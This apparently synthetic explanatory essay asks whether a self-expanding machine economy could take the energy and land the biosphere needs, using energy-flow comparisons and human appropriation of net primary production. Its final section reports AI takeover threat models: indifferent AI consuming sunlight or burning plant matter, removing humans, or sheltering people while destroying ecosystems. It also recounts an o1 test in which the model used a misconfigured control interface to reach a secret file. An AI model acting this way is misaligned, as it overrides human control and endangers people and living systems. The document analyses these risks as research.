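# Could a self-expanding machine economy crowd out the biosphere's share of energy?

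## The energy of sunlight, plant growth and human industry compared

A self-expanding machine economy is a hypothetical industry in which machines do all the work needed to build more machines, factories and power plants, so output can grow without more human workers. No such industry exists, because factories today need human workers, who can't be manufactured. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) describes how an economy in which robots and AI systems could do every job in production could make all its own inputs, including workers, and use its output to build more capacity. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude that growth would rise dramatically once machines could replicate themselves.

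A self-expanding machine economy would need energy and land, both of which living things already use. People disagree about whether it could take so much that the biosphere, meaning all living things on Earth and the ecosystems they form, would shrink or fail. Some expect machines to take what life needs. Others think machines could leave room for life, and a third group thinks heat would stop the economy's growth on Earth before either happened. All three views depend on the relative sizes of a few very large energy flows.

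### Power, energy and doubling time

Energy is the capacity to do work, measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. A resting human body runs on very roughly 100 watts; a terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts. Sunlight, plant growth and industry all run continuously, so power is the natural measure for comparing them, but statisticians usually publish yearly totals of energy. Dividing a yearly total in joules by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives the average power in watts. If the total is in watt-hours, the divisor is 8,760, the number of hours in a year.

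Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. For steady growth it is roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage, or exactly ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate as a fraction. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts growth in the world's energy supply in 2025 at 1.7 per cent, which implies a doubling time of about 41 years. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts demand growth at 1.3 per cent, which implies 54 years. Solar electricity has grown much faster, doubling roughly every three years, and rose from 1,333 terawatt-hours in 2022 to 2,778 in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). Binder calculates a doubling time of about one year for a fully automated economy.

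An industry that uses 1 TW would use 128 TW after seven doublings. This would take nearly three centuries at the 1.7 per cent annual growth of today's energy supply, 21 years at solar power's recent pace, and seven years at one doubling a year. Ten more doublings would bring it to about 131,000 TW, which is more than all the sunlight the planet absorbs. An industry that keeps doubling therefore stays small beside the natural flows for most of its history, then passes them within a few doublings.

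*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours, as an example of how fast self-copying things can grow. Duckweed uses the sunlight it collects to make more duckweed, which collects more sunlight. Nothing can double forever, though, and duckweed stops spreading when it has covered the pond.

### From sunlight to plant growth

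Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. Earth's cross-section of 127.5 million square kilometres intercepts a total of just over 173,000 TW. Clouds, air, ice and bright ground reflect about 30 per cent of this back to space. The remaining 120,000 TW or so warms the air, sea and land, and then leaves as infrared radiation. Kleidon (2022) calculated from satellite data that the land surface absorbs about 20,700 TW (*How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?*).

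Plants turn a very small part of this energy into food. *Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production* (Haberl, Erb and Krausmann, 2014) defines gross primary production as all the carbon dioxide that plants and other photosynthesising organisms fix. Net primary production, or NPP, is the carbon that remains after these organisms burn some to stay alive. Nearly all other life feeds on NPP, which is only about half of gross primary production, according to *Understanding the Earth as a whole system* (2020).

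Kleidon estimates that the molecules that catch light in a leaf turn at least 76 per cent of the light energy they use into separated electric charge. More energy is lost in making sugar, so 1,387 kilojoules of light yield only 480 kilojoules of sugar. Plants can also use only about 55 per cent of the solar spectrum, which limits the conversion of sunlight into sugar to a little under 19 per cent. Real ecosystems generally achieve less than 3 per cent, and the average over all land, including deserts, is about 0.6 per cent. Kleidon attributes the gap between this limit and actual yields mainly to the movement of air and water. A leaf has to open its pores to take in carbon dioxide, and it loses about a kilogram of water for every two grams of carbon it gains. Growth therefore slows where water is short or the air does not carry vapour away, even in bright light.

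Converting NPP into watts requires the energy content of plant matter. Kleidon gives 39 to 40 kilojoules per gram of carbon for carbohydrate; the calculation here uses 38, a slightly more cautious value. At that value, a billion tonnes of carbon a year is 10^15 grams × 38,000 joules per gram ÷ 31.6 million seconds, or 1.2 TW.

Silsbe, Fox and colleagues (*Global declines in net primary production in the ocean color era*, 2025) estimated ocean NPP from 25 years of satellite measurements of seawater colour, which shows how much light the plankton absorb. Their average was 56.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or about 68 TW.

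The land figure is less direct. Haberl and colleagues report that without human land use, vegetation would have produced about 66 billion tonnes in 2000. Their figures imply that land use had removed about 6 billion of this, leaving 60 billion tonnes, or 72 TW. Half of the observed gross production that Kleidon cites, 123 billion tonnes, is nearly the same. Kleidon's own physical model gives a much higher land NPP of 89 billion tonnes, or 112 TW, but its evaporation is also a third higher than the observed estimate, so the lower figure looks safer.

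Land and ocean together thus produce about 117 billion tonnes, or 140 TW. The most commonly quoted total is lower, and comes from the ecologist Christopher Field and colleagues, who in 1998 estimated about 105 billion tonnes, or roughly 125 TW. Most of the difference is in the ocean, where newer satellite work finds more growth. A round 125 TW is a reasonable benchmark, though it may be 10 or 15 per cent too low.

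From 2003 to 2021, NPP on land rose by 0.20 billion tonnes of carbon each year while NPP in the ocean fell by 0.12 billion, according to *Contrasting biological production trends over land and ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which combined several satellite products. Global NPP grew by 0.11 billion tonnes a year, with an uncertainty of 0.13 billion, so it is not certain that the total rose. That growth is equivalent to adding about 0.13 TW each year, while human energy supply grew by about 0.3 TW in 2025.

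### The flows side by side

The Energy Institute puts humanity's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), 86 per cent of it from fossil fuels. Electricity demand was 31,779 terawatt-hours, according to Ember's figure reported in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026).

| Flow | Average power (TW) | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
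| Sunlight Earth intercepts | 173,000 | 1,361 W/m² × 127.5 million km² |
| Sunlight Earth absorbs | 120,000 | about 70 per cent of the sunlight intercepted |
| Sunlight the land surface absorbs | 20,700 | 141 W/m² × 147 million km² |
| Global NPP, usual estimate | 125 | 105 billion tonnes of carbon × 1.2 |
| Global NPP, newer estimates | 140 | 117 billion tonnes of carbon × 1.2 |
| NPP on land | 72 | 60 billion tonnes of carbon × 1.2 |
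| NPP in the ocean | 68 | 56.8 billion tonnes of carbon × 1.2 |
| Human primary energy | 19 | 600 exajoules ÷ 31.6 million seconds |
| World electricity | 3.6 | 31,779 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours |
| Solar electricity | 0.32 | 2,778 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours |

Human industry already uses energy at about 15 per cent of the rate at which all the plants and plankton on Earth store it. Industry's use is less than one part in 6,000 of the sunlight the planet absorbs. How close a growing industry seems to a natural limit therefore depends on whether it is compared with plant and plankton growth or with absorbed sunlight.

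The 19 TW figure for human use is primary energy, which counts fuel before anyone burns it. About two-thirds of the world's energy supply ends up as wasted heat, as the think tank Ember notes in its foreword to the Energy Institute's review, so a machine economy that ran on solar electricity would get more work out of each terawatt than today's industry gets out of coal and oil. Most of the 19 TW also does not come from present plant growth. Kleidon (2011), in *How does the earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium*, added industrial energy to the plant growth that people appropriate and got a human total of the order of 50 TW. That sum is a fair measure of the scale of human activity, but not of what people take from other species. Fossil fuel stores the photosynthesis of the distant past, so burning it removes no food from a living food web, and the damage it does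 comes through the climate.

### What living things get from sunlight

The 125 TW in plant matter is only the part of the sunlight that living things eat. Sunlight also keeps the surface warm enough for liquid water, drives the winds and lifts the water that falls as rain. Comparing machines' energy use with 125 TW therefore leaves out much of the energy the biosphere depends on.

These services use far more energy than plants store as food. In Kleidon's accounts for the land, evaporation takes about 7,000 TW, compared with 112 TW of NPP in the same model. Plants on land depend on about 60 watts of evaporation for every watt they store. *Empowering the Earth system by technology* (2020) concludes more generally that the biosphere's capacity to generate energy depends on the work of the physical climate system. Life therefore relies on many thousands of terawatts of sunlight, most of which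 organisms never consume as food.

A machine economy that used 125 TW would not necessarily deprive living things of energy, because solar panels capture sunlight directly and far more efficiently than leaves. Kleidon calculates that 550,000 square kilometres of panels at 20 per cent efficiency could supply 18 TW, roughly the human energy demand of a few years ago. At the same rate, 125 TW would need about 3.8 million square kilometres, or some 2.6 per cent of the land. This figure is optimistic because it allows no space between the panels or for anything else. Much of that area could in principle be in deserts where almost nothing grows for lack of water, so the panels there would intercept very little sunlight that any food web uses.

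A much smaller economy could do great harm if it replaced its fossil fuels with wood and crops, a case Kleidon also considers. To supply 18 TW, it would have to harvest a quarter of all plant growth on land, on top of what people already take. It would be one-seventh the size of the desert solar economy but would take far more food from other species.

### Three routes of harm

The effect of a machine economy on living things depends on more than its size. It could harm them by covering or shading ground, harvesting living matter, or changing heat or climate, and each of these is measured differently.

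**Covering or shading ground** prevents plant growth. Factories, roads, mines and solar farms all do this. The natural measure of the loss is area weighted by how much would have grown there, so a square kilometre of bare desert counts for almost nothing compared with one of rainforest. Haberl and colleagues treat growth lost to land conversion as a separate part of human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP), the share of potential plant growth that people harvest or prevent through land use. HANPP on land was about a quarter in 2005. Haberl and colleagues note that the loss from land conversion can be negative, since irrigation and fertiliser sometimes make land grow more than its natural vegetation would.

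**Harvesting living matter** removes existing growth before other organisms can eat it. It is the other part of HANPP in the same accounts and can be measured in tonnes of carbon or terawatts of NPP. This is the only case in which an industry's energy use can properly be compared directly with the 125 TW, because each watt the machines take leaves one watt less for other organisms. Industry today harvests mostly for food, feed, fibre and wood. A machine economy would not need food and, if it had solar panels or reactors, would have little reason to burn plants.

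**Changing heat or climate** can reduce growth on land and in water that no machine touches. The usual measure is radiative forcing, a change in Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. Its causes include greenhouse gases and waste heat, which almost all used energy eventually becomes. This may already be affecting the ocean. Silsbe and colleagues found that ocean NPP fell by 7.4 per cent, or about 5 TW, over their 25-year record. They suggest that a warmer surface layer mixes less with the deep water below it, so fewer nutrients reach the plankton. The size of the loss is uncertain because ocean NPP varies widely from year to year, and Zhang and colleagues found a slower decline that fell just short of statistical significance. But if this explanation is right, an industry using less than 20 TW has already reduced growth in the ocean by several terawatts, almost entirely through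 the gases it emits.

Industry can also poison living things or take their water, and energy accounting measures neither harm well. How industry's energy use affects the biosphere depends largely on the power source. A wood-burning plant does most of its damage through harvesting. A solar farm on fertile land does most of its damage by covering ground, while the same farm in a desert mainly changes how much sunlight the surface absorbs and where the heat is released. A fusion reactor would cover little ground and harvest nothing, but all the energy it released would be extra heat for Earth to radiate away.

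## How much land and plant growth humanity already takes

People already take about a quarter of the growth that plants on land could produce, mostly to feed themselves and their livestock. Ecologists call this share human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP). They designed the measure for farms and forests, but it can also include the solar parks and factories that a machine economy would add.

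### HANPP on a single hectare

Haberl and colleagues define HANPP by comparing two amounts of plant growth. The first, potential NPP, is what natural vegetation would produce on a piece of land, in a given climate, if nobody used the land. The second is the growth that stays in the ecosystem after harvest, available for animals, fungi and microbes to eat.

HANPP = potential NPP − NPP left in the ecosystem

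An equivalent formula separates the two ways in which people reduce what is left:

HANPP = (potential NPP − actual NPP) + harvest

Actual NPP is the growth of the vegetation now on the land, so the term in brackets is the growth lost through land use. Harvest includes plant matter that people kill but don't use, such as roots, straw left on the field and vegetation burned in fires people start.

Suppose the natural vegetation on a hectare would produce 8 tonnes of carbon a year. A farmer clears it, plants a crop that produces 6 tonnes a year, and harvests 5 of them. Land use has reduced growth by 2 tonnes and the harvest has removed 5, so HANPP is 7. A company then replaces the crop with a solar park, where the grass under and between the panels produces 2 tonnes a year. Nobody cuts the grass, so the harvest is zero, but land use now reduces growth by 6 tonnes, so HANPP is 6. The last column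 of the table adds a field where irrigation and fertiliser raise growth above the natural level.

| Tonnes of carbon a year | Crop | Solar park | Irrigated, fertilised crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential NPP | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Actual NPP | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Growth lost through land use | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| Harvest | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Left in the ecosystem | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| HANPP | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Nobody harvests anything from the solar park, yet it leaves other species only one tonne more plant growth than the crop did. A machine economy would add to HANPP mainly by preventing plant growth with its panels, factories, mines and roads. Paving the whole hectare would raise HANPP to its maximum of 8 tonnes, because the remaining growth cannot fall below zero. Paving a desert hectare with a potential of 0.1 tonnes would add only 0.1 tonnes.

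Replacing the crop with a solar park can raise total HANPP, even though it lowers HANPP on that hectare from 7 to 6. People still want the 5 tonnes of food. If another farmer clears a natural hectare to grow them, HANPP there rises from 0 to 7, and the total for the two hectares rises from 7 to 13. Counting only the solar park's hectare would miss this increase and make the change look like a small gain for wildlife.

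National counts have a similar problem with trade. A country that imports its food or timber can have low HANPP at home while its consumers cause high HANPP abroad. Haberl and colleagues therefore distinguish HANPP within a territory from "embodied" HANPP, which assigns to each product the appropriation along its whole production chain. Accounting for an automated industry with mines on one continent and data centres on another would require embodied HANPP.

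### Estimates of the global share

The first estimate, made in 1973 by the ecologists Robert Whittaker and Gene Likens, raised little alarm. It put the food, feed and timber that people used directly at about 3 per cent of plant growth on land, measured as net primary production (NPP).

In 1986 Peter Vitousek and colleagues published three estimates of humanity's share of potential NPP on land, each counting more than the last. The low estimate counted only what people and livestock consumed, and again came to about 3 per cent. The middle estimate, 27 per cent, added everything that grew on land under human control, such as cropland and tree plantations, along with land clearing, fires and logging waste. The high estimate, 39 per cent, also included growth lost through land conversion and degradation. For the hectare of crops above, the low definition would count at most the 5 tonnes taken,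 the middle one all 6 tonnes that grew, and the high one the full 8.

Some people used the high figure to argue that growth had limits. They reasoned that if people already claimed some 40 per cent of plant growth on land, population and consumption could not multiply many times more. According to Haberl and colleagues, this argument lost credibility because critics pointed out, and long-term studies later confirmed, that harvests and economic activity can grow without an equal rise in HANPP.

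In 2007, Haberl's team used detailed maps of land use in 2000 to estimate the global total at 15.6 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or 23.8 per cent of potential NPP. At 1.2 TW per billion tonnes, that is about 19 TW, coincidentally the same as humanity's present use of primary energy. Harvest made up 60 per cent of the total and growth lost through land use 40 per cent.

People ate very little of this directly. They used only two-thirds of the harvested matter; the rest was residues, roots and burnt vegetation. About 60 per cent of the used part fed animals, 16 per cent was wood and 14 per cent was plant food for people. Multiplying these shares gives roughly 0.9 billion tonnes of plant food, from a total appropriation of 15.6 billion. Most of HANPP therefore comes from how people produce food, especially livestock, rather than how much they eat.

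Critics have cited the variety of definitions as a reason to reject HANPP, and one group put the uncertainty at 10 to 55 per cent of potential growth. Haberl and colleagues reply that this group used global averages when detailed maps already existed. When researchers recalculated all three of Vitousek's definitions with data for 2000, they got results close to the originals, so most of the spread comes from the definitions rather than from poor data. This is a good answer to the charge of error, but researchers still have to choose a definition. The one in the formula above is right for measuring how much food remains for other species, because it counts nothing that people leave behind as part of their share.

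Potential NPP is also uncertain. Researchers have to model it because they can't observe vegetation that no longer exists, and estimates across studies range from 54 to 75 billion tonnes a year.

### A doubling in the twentieth century

Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, reconstructed HANPP from 1910 to 2005 by combining potential NPP from a global vegetation model with historical statistics and maps of land use. HANPP rose from 6.9 billion tonnes of carbon in 1910, or 13 per cent of potential NPP, to 14.8 billion in 2005, or 25 per cent. The 2005 tonnage is slightly below the 2007 estimate for 2000, but the percentage is slightly higher because the later study modelled a lower potential NPP. The lower tonnage more likely comes from the calculation than from a real decline.

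Over the same 95 years, population grew nearly fourfold and economic output more than 17-fold. Output doubled about every 23 years, compared with about every 85 years for HANPP. HANPP per person fell from 3.9 tonnes to 2.3, with nearly all of the fall after 1950.

When Krausmann and colleagues varied their data and assumptions, the total increase in HANPP ranged from 99 to 129 per cent, so the doubling looks solid. They had to assume that forestry and grazing on healthy natural grassland do not reduce plant growth, because case studies gave conflicting results. If those uses do reduce it, HANPP is higher than they estimated.

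Methods of production make a large difference to HANPP. In 2005 Latin America, with its heavy exports and large cattle herds on former forest land, appropriated 5.8 tonnes of carbon per person, while Asia appropriated 1.3. HANPP can also fall quickly, though the clearest case followed an economic disaster. In the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, it fell from 22 to 16 per cent of potential NPP after the collapse of communist agriculture.

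Krausmann and colleagues also projected that HANPP would reach only 27 to 29 per cent by 2050 if past gains in efficiency continued. Adding 250 exajoules a year of energy from plants would raise it to 44 per cent. That is about 8 TW, less than half of what humanity uses now.

### Land use and the boundary for living systems today

Crops occupy about 12 per cent of the roughly 130 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica, and pasture about 25 per cent, according to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations. Forest covers about 32 per cent, and people manage a little over a quarter of that forest mainly for timber and other products. Buildings, roads and other artificial surfaces cover about 1 per cent, though estimates vary with what mapmakers include. Much of the rest is desert, rock, ice and scrub.

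Krausmann and colleagues attribute about 85 per cent of human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) to agriculture throughout the period they studied, and only a small part to buildings and infrastructure. If nothing grew on the 1 per cent of land that is built on, and that land were of average fertility, the loss would be about one percentage point of potential NPP. Because industry today takes little plant growth by covering land, past HANPP figures provide almost no evidence about an economy that would reduce plant growth mainly by covering land.

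The planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced in 2009, proposes limits on human pressure on nine Earth-system processes. One of these is biosphere integrity, which has two components. Genetic diversity is measured by the rate at which species die out. Functional integrity concerns the capacity of vegetation to help regulate the Earth system, and its global indicator is HANPP. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar and colleagues, 2025) places the HANPP boundary at 10 per cent of pre-industrial NPP and the start of the high-risk zone at 20 per cent. It puts the current value at 30 per cent.

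According to the twentieth-century reconstruction, human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) was already 13 per cent in 1910 and 18 per cent in 1950. Sakschewski and colleagues define the 10 per cent boundary as the point beyond which the chance of serious damage starts to grow. Humanity has probably been above it for more than a century, so it cannot be a point at which ecosystems promptly collapse. The figures do not show how much more appropriation the biosphere could bear, because damage could appear long after the pressure that causes it.

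A global average also doesn't show how the pressure varies from place to place. Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues (2025), in *Breaching planetary boundaries*, mapped functional integrity with LPJmL, a computer model of global vegetation. They divided the land into cells half a degree wide, about 55 kilometres at the equator, and ran the model for every year since 1600. For each cell they calculated HANPP, which measures human pressure, and EcoRisk, which measures how far an ecosystem's condition has shifted in response to land use and climate change.

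Stenzel and colleagues then set local thresholds for damage by comparing both indicators with independent measures of ecosystem integrity. By this measure, 60 per cent of the land area is now beyond its local boundary, and 38 per cent is at high risk of degradation. According to SciTechDaily, the overshoot is concentrated in Europe, Asia and North America, where farming has transformed the most land.

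The 60 per cent figure is a share of land area and the 30 per cent figure is a share of plant growth, so neither updates the other. Stenzel and colleagues have not yet found a planetary threshold, the share of land that could safely be past its local limit. Their map shows that a machine economy spreading across the industrial regions would mostly build in places already under strain.

### Why 30 per cent became 21 per cent

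Globaïa's *7 of 9 Planetary Boundaries are breached* (2026), a companion site to the *Planetary Health Check 2026* of Caesar and Rockström (2026), gives HANPP as 21 per cent rather than 30 per cent.

A real fall of that size in one year is hardly possible. Nine percentage points of land NPP is more than 5 billion tonnes of carbon a year, about as much as humanity added to its appropriation between 1950 and 2005. Farmers would have had to give up an enormous area of land or a large part of their harvest, causing a famine that would have been widely reported.

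The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which produced the 2026 assessment, announced in *Planetary Health Check 2026 finds mounting pressures across Earth's life support systems* (2026) that all seven breached planetary boundaries were still getting worse. Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) lists biosphere integrity among the four boundaries in the high-risk zone.

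The companion site's figure for remaining forest moved in the same odd direction. It is now 64 per cent of the original extent, up from 59 per cent in the 2025 edition, and forests do not regrow that fast. New data or new definitions most likely explain both changes. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* warns generally that each edition rescales its readings to its own definitions, so a value can change even when the planet has not.

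The choice of baseline is one possible cause. Extra carbon dioxide in the air makes plants grow faster, so potential NPP is higher today than it was before industry. Krausmann and colleagues' figures imply a potential of about 53 billion tonnes in 1910 and 59 billion in 2005. Dividing the 2005 appropriation by the 1910 potential gives 28 per cent instead of 25. Switching from a pre-industrial to a present-day baseline could therefore lower the estimate by a few points, but probably not by nine, so a narrower definition of appropriation or a different vegetation model may also have contributed.

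The two values should not be read as a trend. Both are at least twice the boundary, but the newer one, 21 per cent, is barely above the 20 per cent high-risk line, so a modest change in method could put the world in a different risk zone.

### What the measure leaves out

HANPP measures the food available to other species, but species can also die out because of hunting, introduced predators and the breaking up of habitat, which may leave plant growth unchanged. Some ecologists hypothesize that ecosystems with more energy flowing through them support more species, which would make HANPP a measure of pressure on biodiversity. The planetary boundaries framework tracks extinction separately. Sakschewski and colleagues estimate 100 to 1,000 extinctions per million species each year, against a boundary of 10. At 100 per million, a group of 10,000 species would lose one a year.

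The standard figures exclude the ocean, although plankton produce nearly half of global NPP. According to Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025*, a summary of that year's assessment, researchers are preparing a measure of functional integrity for the sea. Until they finish it, floating solar farms or seabed mines could do considerable harm without changing HANPP.

Farming that raises yields with chemicals is a harder case because HANPP can make it look harmless. In the table above, HANPP is 7 for both the irrigated and fertilised field, which yields 8 tonnes, and the ordinary field, which yields 5. HANPP does not include the fertiliser that washes into rivers or the pesticide in the soil, and these effects are large. Sakschewski and colleagues report that farmers apply 18.2 million tonnes of mined phosphorus a year, nearly three times the proposed boundary, and that nitrogen use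 is also well over its limit.

Researchers who use HANPP mostly accept these points. Krausmann and colleagues warn that higher yields have often come with soil degradation, loss of biodiversity and heavy use of fossil energy. Researchers usually respond by reading HANPP alongside other indicators, as the planetary boundaries framework does by setting separate limits for nutrients, synthetic chemicals, fresh water and extinction. This works for assessing the planet, but it would work less well if a government made HANPP its only legal limit on industry, because a company could then stay within the limit while polluting a desert or operating at sea.

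### Would appropriation also grow slowly in a machine economy?

Human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP) rose by only about a fifth with each doubling of economic output in the twentieth century. Krausmann and colleagues identify several causes, most of which depend on the customers being human.

People can eat only so much, and as they grew richer they spent most of their extra money on things other than food and timber. The total harvest of plant matter therefore rose almost exactly in line with population, while income rose far faster. Machines' energy use has no comparable limit. An economy of machines that build machines would need more energy with every doubling, unless efficiency improved just as quickly.

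Higher crop yields also helped. In the early twentieth century, HANPP was about 2.1 tonnes for each tonne of carbon people harvested, and by 2005 it had fallen to 1.6 tonnes. The area under crops nearly doubled, from 7 to 13 million square kilometres, but the plant growth lost per square metre of cropland halved. Better solar panels could similarly let machines get more power from the same land. But panels cannot convert more than 100% of the sunlight they receive, so these gains must eventually stop, while an economy could keep doubling.

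Fossil fuels also reduced the demand for land. Coal, oil and gas replaced firewood, and tractors replaced horses and oxen that had to graze. In Austria before 1950, draft animals needed 15 to 20 per cent of all farmland and plant harvest. HANPP therefore grew slowly partly because fossil fuels shifted harm from the land to the climate. An economy that switched to solar power would again need land for its energy supply, although panels yield far more energy per hectare than fodder or firewood.

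Even if the old relation held, it would do little to limit HANPP under fast economic growth. Starting from 25 per cent and rising by a fifth with each doubling of output, HANPP would reach the whole of potential plant growth after seven or eight doublings. That would take about 170 years at the last century's pace, but less than eight years at one doubling a year. This extrapolates from a single century of human demand, and further appropriation would become harder long before 100 per cent, but it shows that HANPP rose slowly in good part because the economy grew slowly.

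Growth in built land would start from a much lower base. If artificial surfaces now cover 1 per cent of the land and their area grew in step with output, five doublings of output would bring them to 32 per cent, nearly as much as all crops and pasture today. A machine economy could also displace far less plant growth than the human one has, since it would need no farmland and could build in deserts, but its owners would have to choose deserts over fertile land closer to water, ports and existing power lines.

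## The case that machines would take the energy living things need

Some writers doubt that a machine economy would leave fertile land alone, even though it could build in deserts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, expect AI systems that place no value on living things to take control of industry. Economists and other researchers describe a slower process that could happen without hostility or a takeover, in which machines or their owners would pay more for land and energy than anyone could pay to keep them for people and wildlife.

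Either argument could be right without the other. The argument from indifference would fail if an AI valued living things, but buyers in a market can still cause a forest to be replaced even when none of them wishes it harm.

### Why a small cost might still be too much

Some people who want AI developed as fast as possible argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would have no use for Earth because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues only against that inference.

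Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical array of orbiting solar collectors. To keep Earth lit, it has to leave a gap. Earth blocks light over an area of πR², where R is its radius, while the Sun's light at Earth's distance d has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore R²/4d², or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77 but doesn't, because he has no particular wish to, and an AI might likewise not leave Earth its sunlight, even though the share is tiny.

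The argument rests on three premises: the AI has a goal that more energy always helps it achieve a little better, nobody can stop it or give it enough reason to stop, and it places no value on what lives on Earth. If all three are true, the AI closes the gap, however small. The essay assumes the third premise without defending it, and most of the essay's critics reject that premise.

Yudkowsky spends more effort on the first premise, since an AI might stop at a few gigawatts. He argues that if a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He also points to a security test of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model. The server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to launch a new copy of the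 server with a command that printed the secret file. He argues that training a model to solve hard problems also trains it to persist in this way. MIRI's *The Problem* claims more generally that power and resources help with most goals an AI could have.

Yudkowsky's other example is Stockfish, a chess program that competes for every pawn although nobody designed it to value pawns for their own sake. By contrast, HexHex, which learned the board game Hex by maximising its chance of winning, often takes more moves than it needs once it is sure to win. Its developers tried penalising slow victories, but this either did nothing or made the program play worse. So training a system to win doesn't automatically make it relentlessly acquisitive. The premise is easier to defend as a claim about groups. If many powerful AIs exist and only a few of them try to expand without limit, those few will do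 most of the expanding unless the others restrain them.

Commenters on the essay objected that Arnault does give money away, perhaps 0.1 per cent of his fortune so far, and that people would be asking to keep something they already have, which is more sympathetic than asking for a gift. Yudkowsky replies that the comparison concerns only goals in which the rich party has no interest. Even if Arnault gave $77 each to random causes until he was bankrupt, he could fund only about two billion of them, far fewer than the number of possible causes. This answers people who infer safety from abundance alone, but it leaves open whether an AI would have some interest in Earth.

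### The biosphere as fuel

A Dyson swarm would starve life by blocking its light. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that an indifferent AI would have reasons to consume the biosphere directly. Plants and animals contain energy, which an AI could take as well as the Sun's. It would harvest living matter whenever the harvest yielded more energy than it used. Soares also thinks a superintelligence would want to remove people in case they built a rival to it.

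Soares recalls, without having checked for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to it in a day. This can be checked using *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018), in which Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated that land plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of carbon. Spread over the 130 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica, that is about 3.5 kilograms per square metre. At 38 kilojoules per gram of carbon, burning it would release 131 megajoules (MJ). Sunlight reaching the ground averages very roughly 200 watts per square metre over day, night and the seasons, or 17 MJ a day.

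| One square metre of average land | Energy (MJ) |
|---|---|
| Heat from burning all the plant matter on it | 131 |
| Sunlight in one day | 17 |
| Electricity from burning the plants, at 38 per cent efficiency | 50 |
| Electricity from a solar panel in one day, at 20 per cent efficiency | 3.5 |
| Electricity from the same panel in 25 years | 32,000 |

The ratio is between seven and eight. It rises to nearly 11 if we count only the sunlight that land absorbs, about 12 MJ a day, so Soares remembered correctly. Dense rainforest holds several times the average, and desert holds almost nothing. Wet wood yields less than these figures suggest because some of the heat boils off its water.

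Solar panels would take about two weeks to generate as much electricity as burning the plants on the same ground, and over 25 years they would generate about 600 times as much. An AI seeking energy would gain far more in the long run from using the land for panels than from burning the plants.

The plants on land hold about 17,000 exajoules, enough to run today's human economy for 28 years. An economy that started at today's 19 TW and doubled every year would use all of that energy in under four and a half years. Proved reserves of coal, oil and gas hold roughly twice as much energy in a far more convenient form. The Sun emits 17,000 exajoules in about 45 microseconds, so burning the plants would add almost nothing to the energy supply of an AI with a Dyson swarm.

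Soares argues that an AI would want the fuel anyway because a faster start would let it send probes to galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of reach. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied beneath the post, called this gain a rounding error, and the figures above support him. He thinks it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would wreck Earth's climate. The biosphere would then die from pollution and heat rather than from being harvested for fuel.

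### What an AI that cared slightly would pay

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, but he thinks indifference is a poor explanation of why it would. He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, and that keeping Earth habitable would delay its expansion by something like a month. Because the AI would give up so little by sparing people, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would determine what it did. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on the environment, the fair treatment of fictional characters and respect for gods they don't believe in. Christiano sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would have no such preferences.

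Ryan Greenblatt developed this reasoning in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which distinguishes preserving Earth from keeping people alive. Preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. Keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and storing their minds as computer simulations might take only a trillionth. An AI with an extremely weak preference for keeping people alive might therefore move them into shelters, then boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere.

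Yudkowsky's own arithmetic also supports this case. Eight billion human bodies at 100 watts each use 0.8 TW, less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight Earth intercepts. An AI that cared only about keeping people alive could supply this energy with machines that make food, without forests or plankton. Living ecosystems would survive only if the AI valued them for themselves or respected the wishes of people who did.

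Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI in full control would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent. He allows a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or never got round to acting on it. After further adjustments, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so the exact numbers are weak evidence. But industrial expansion must be more likely to destroy most ecosystems than to kill most people, because shelters that could protect people would not hold ecosystems.

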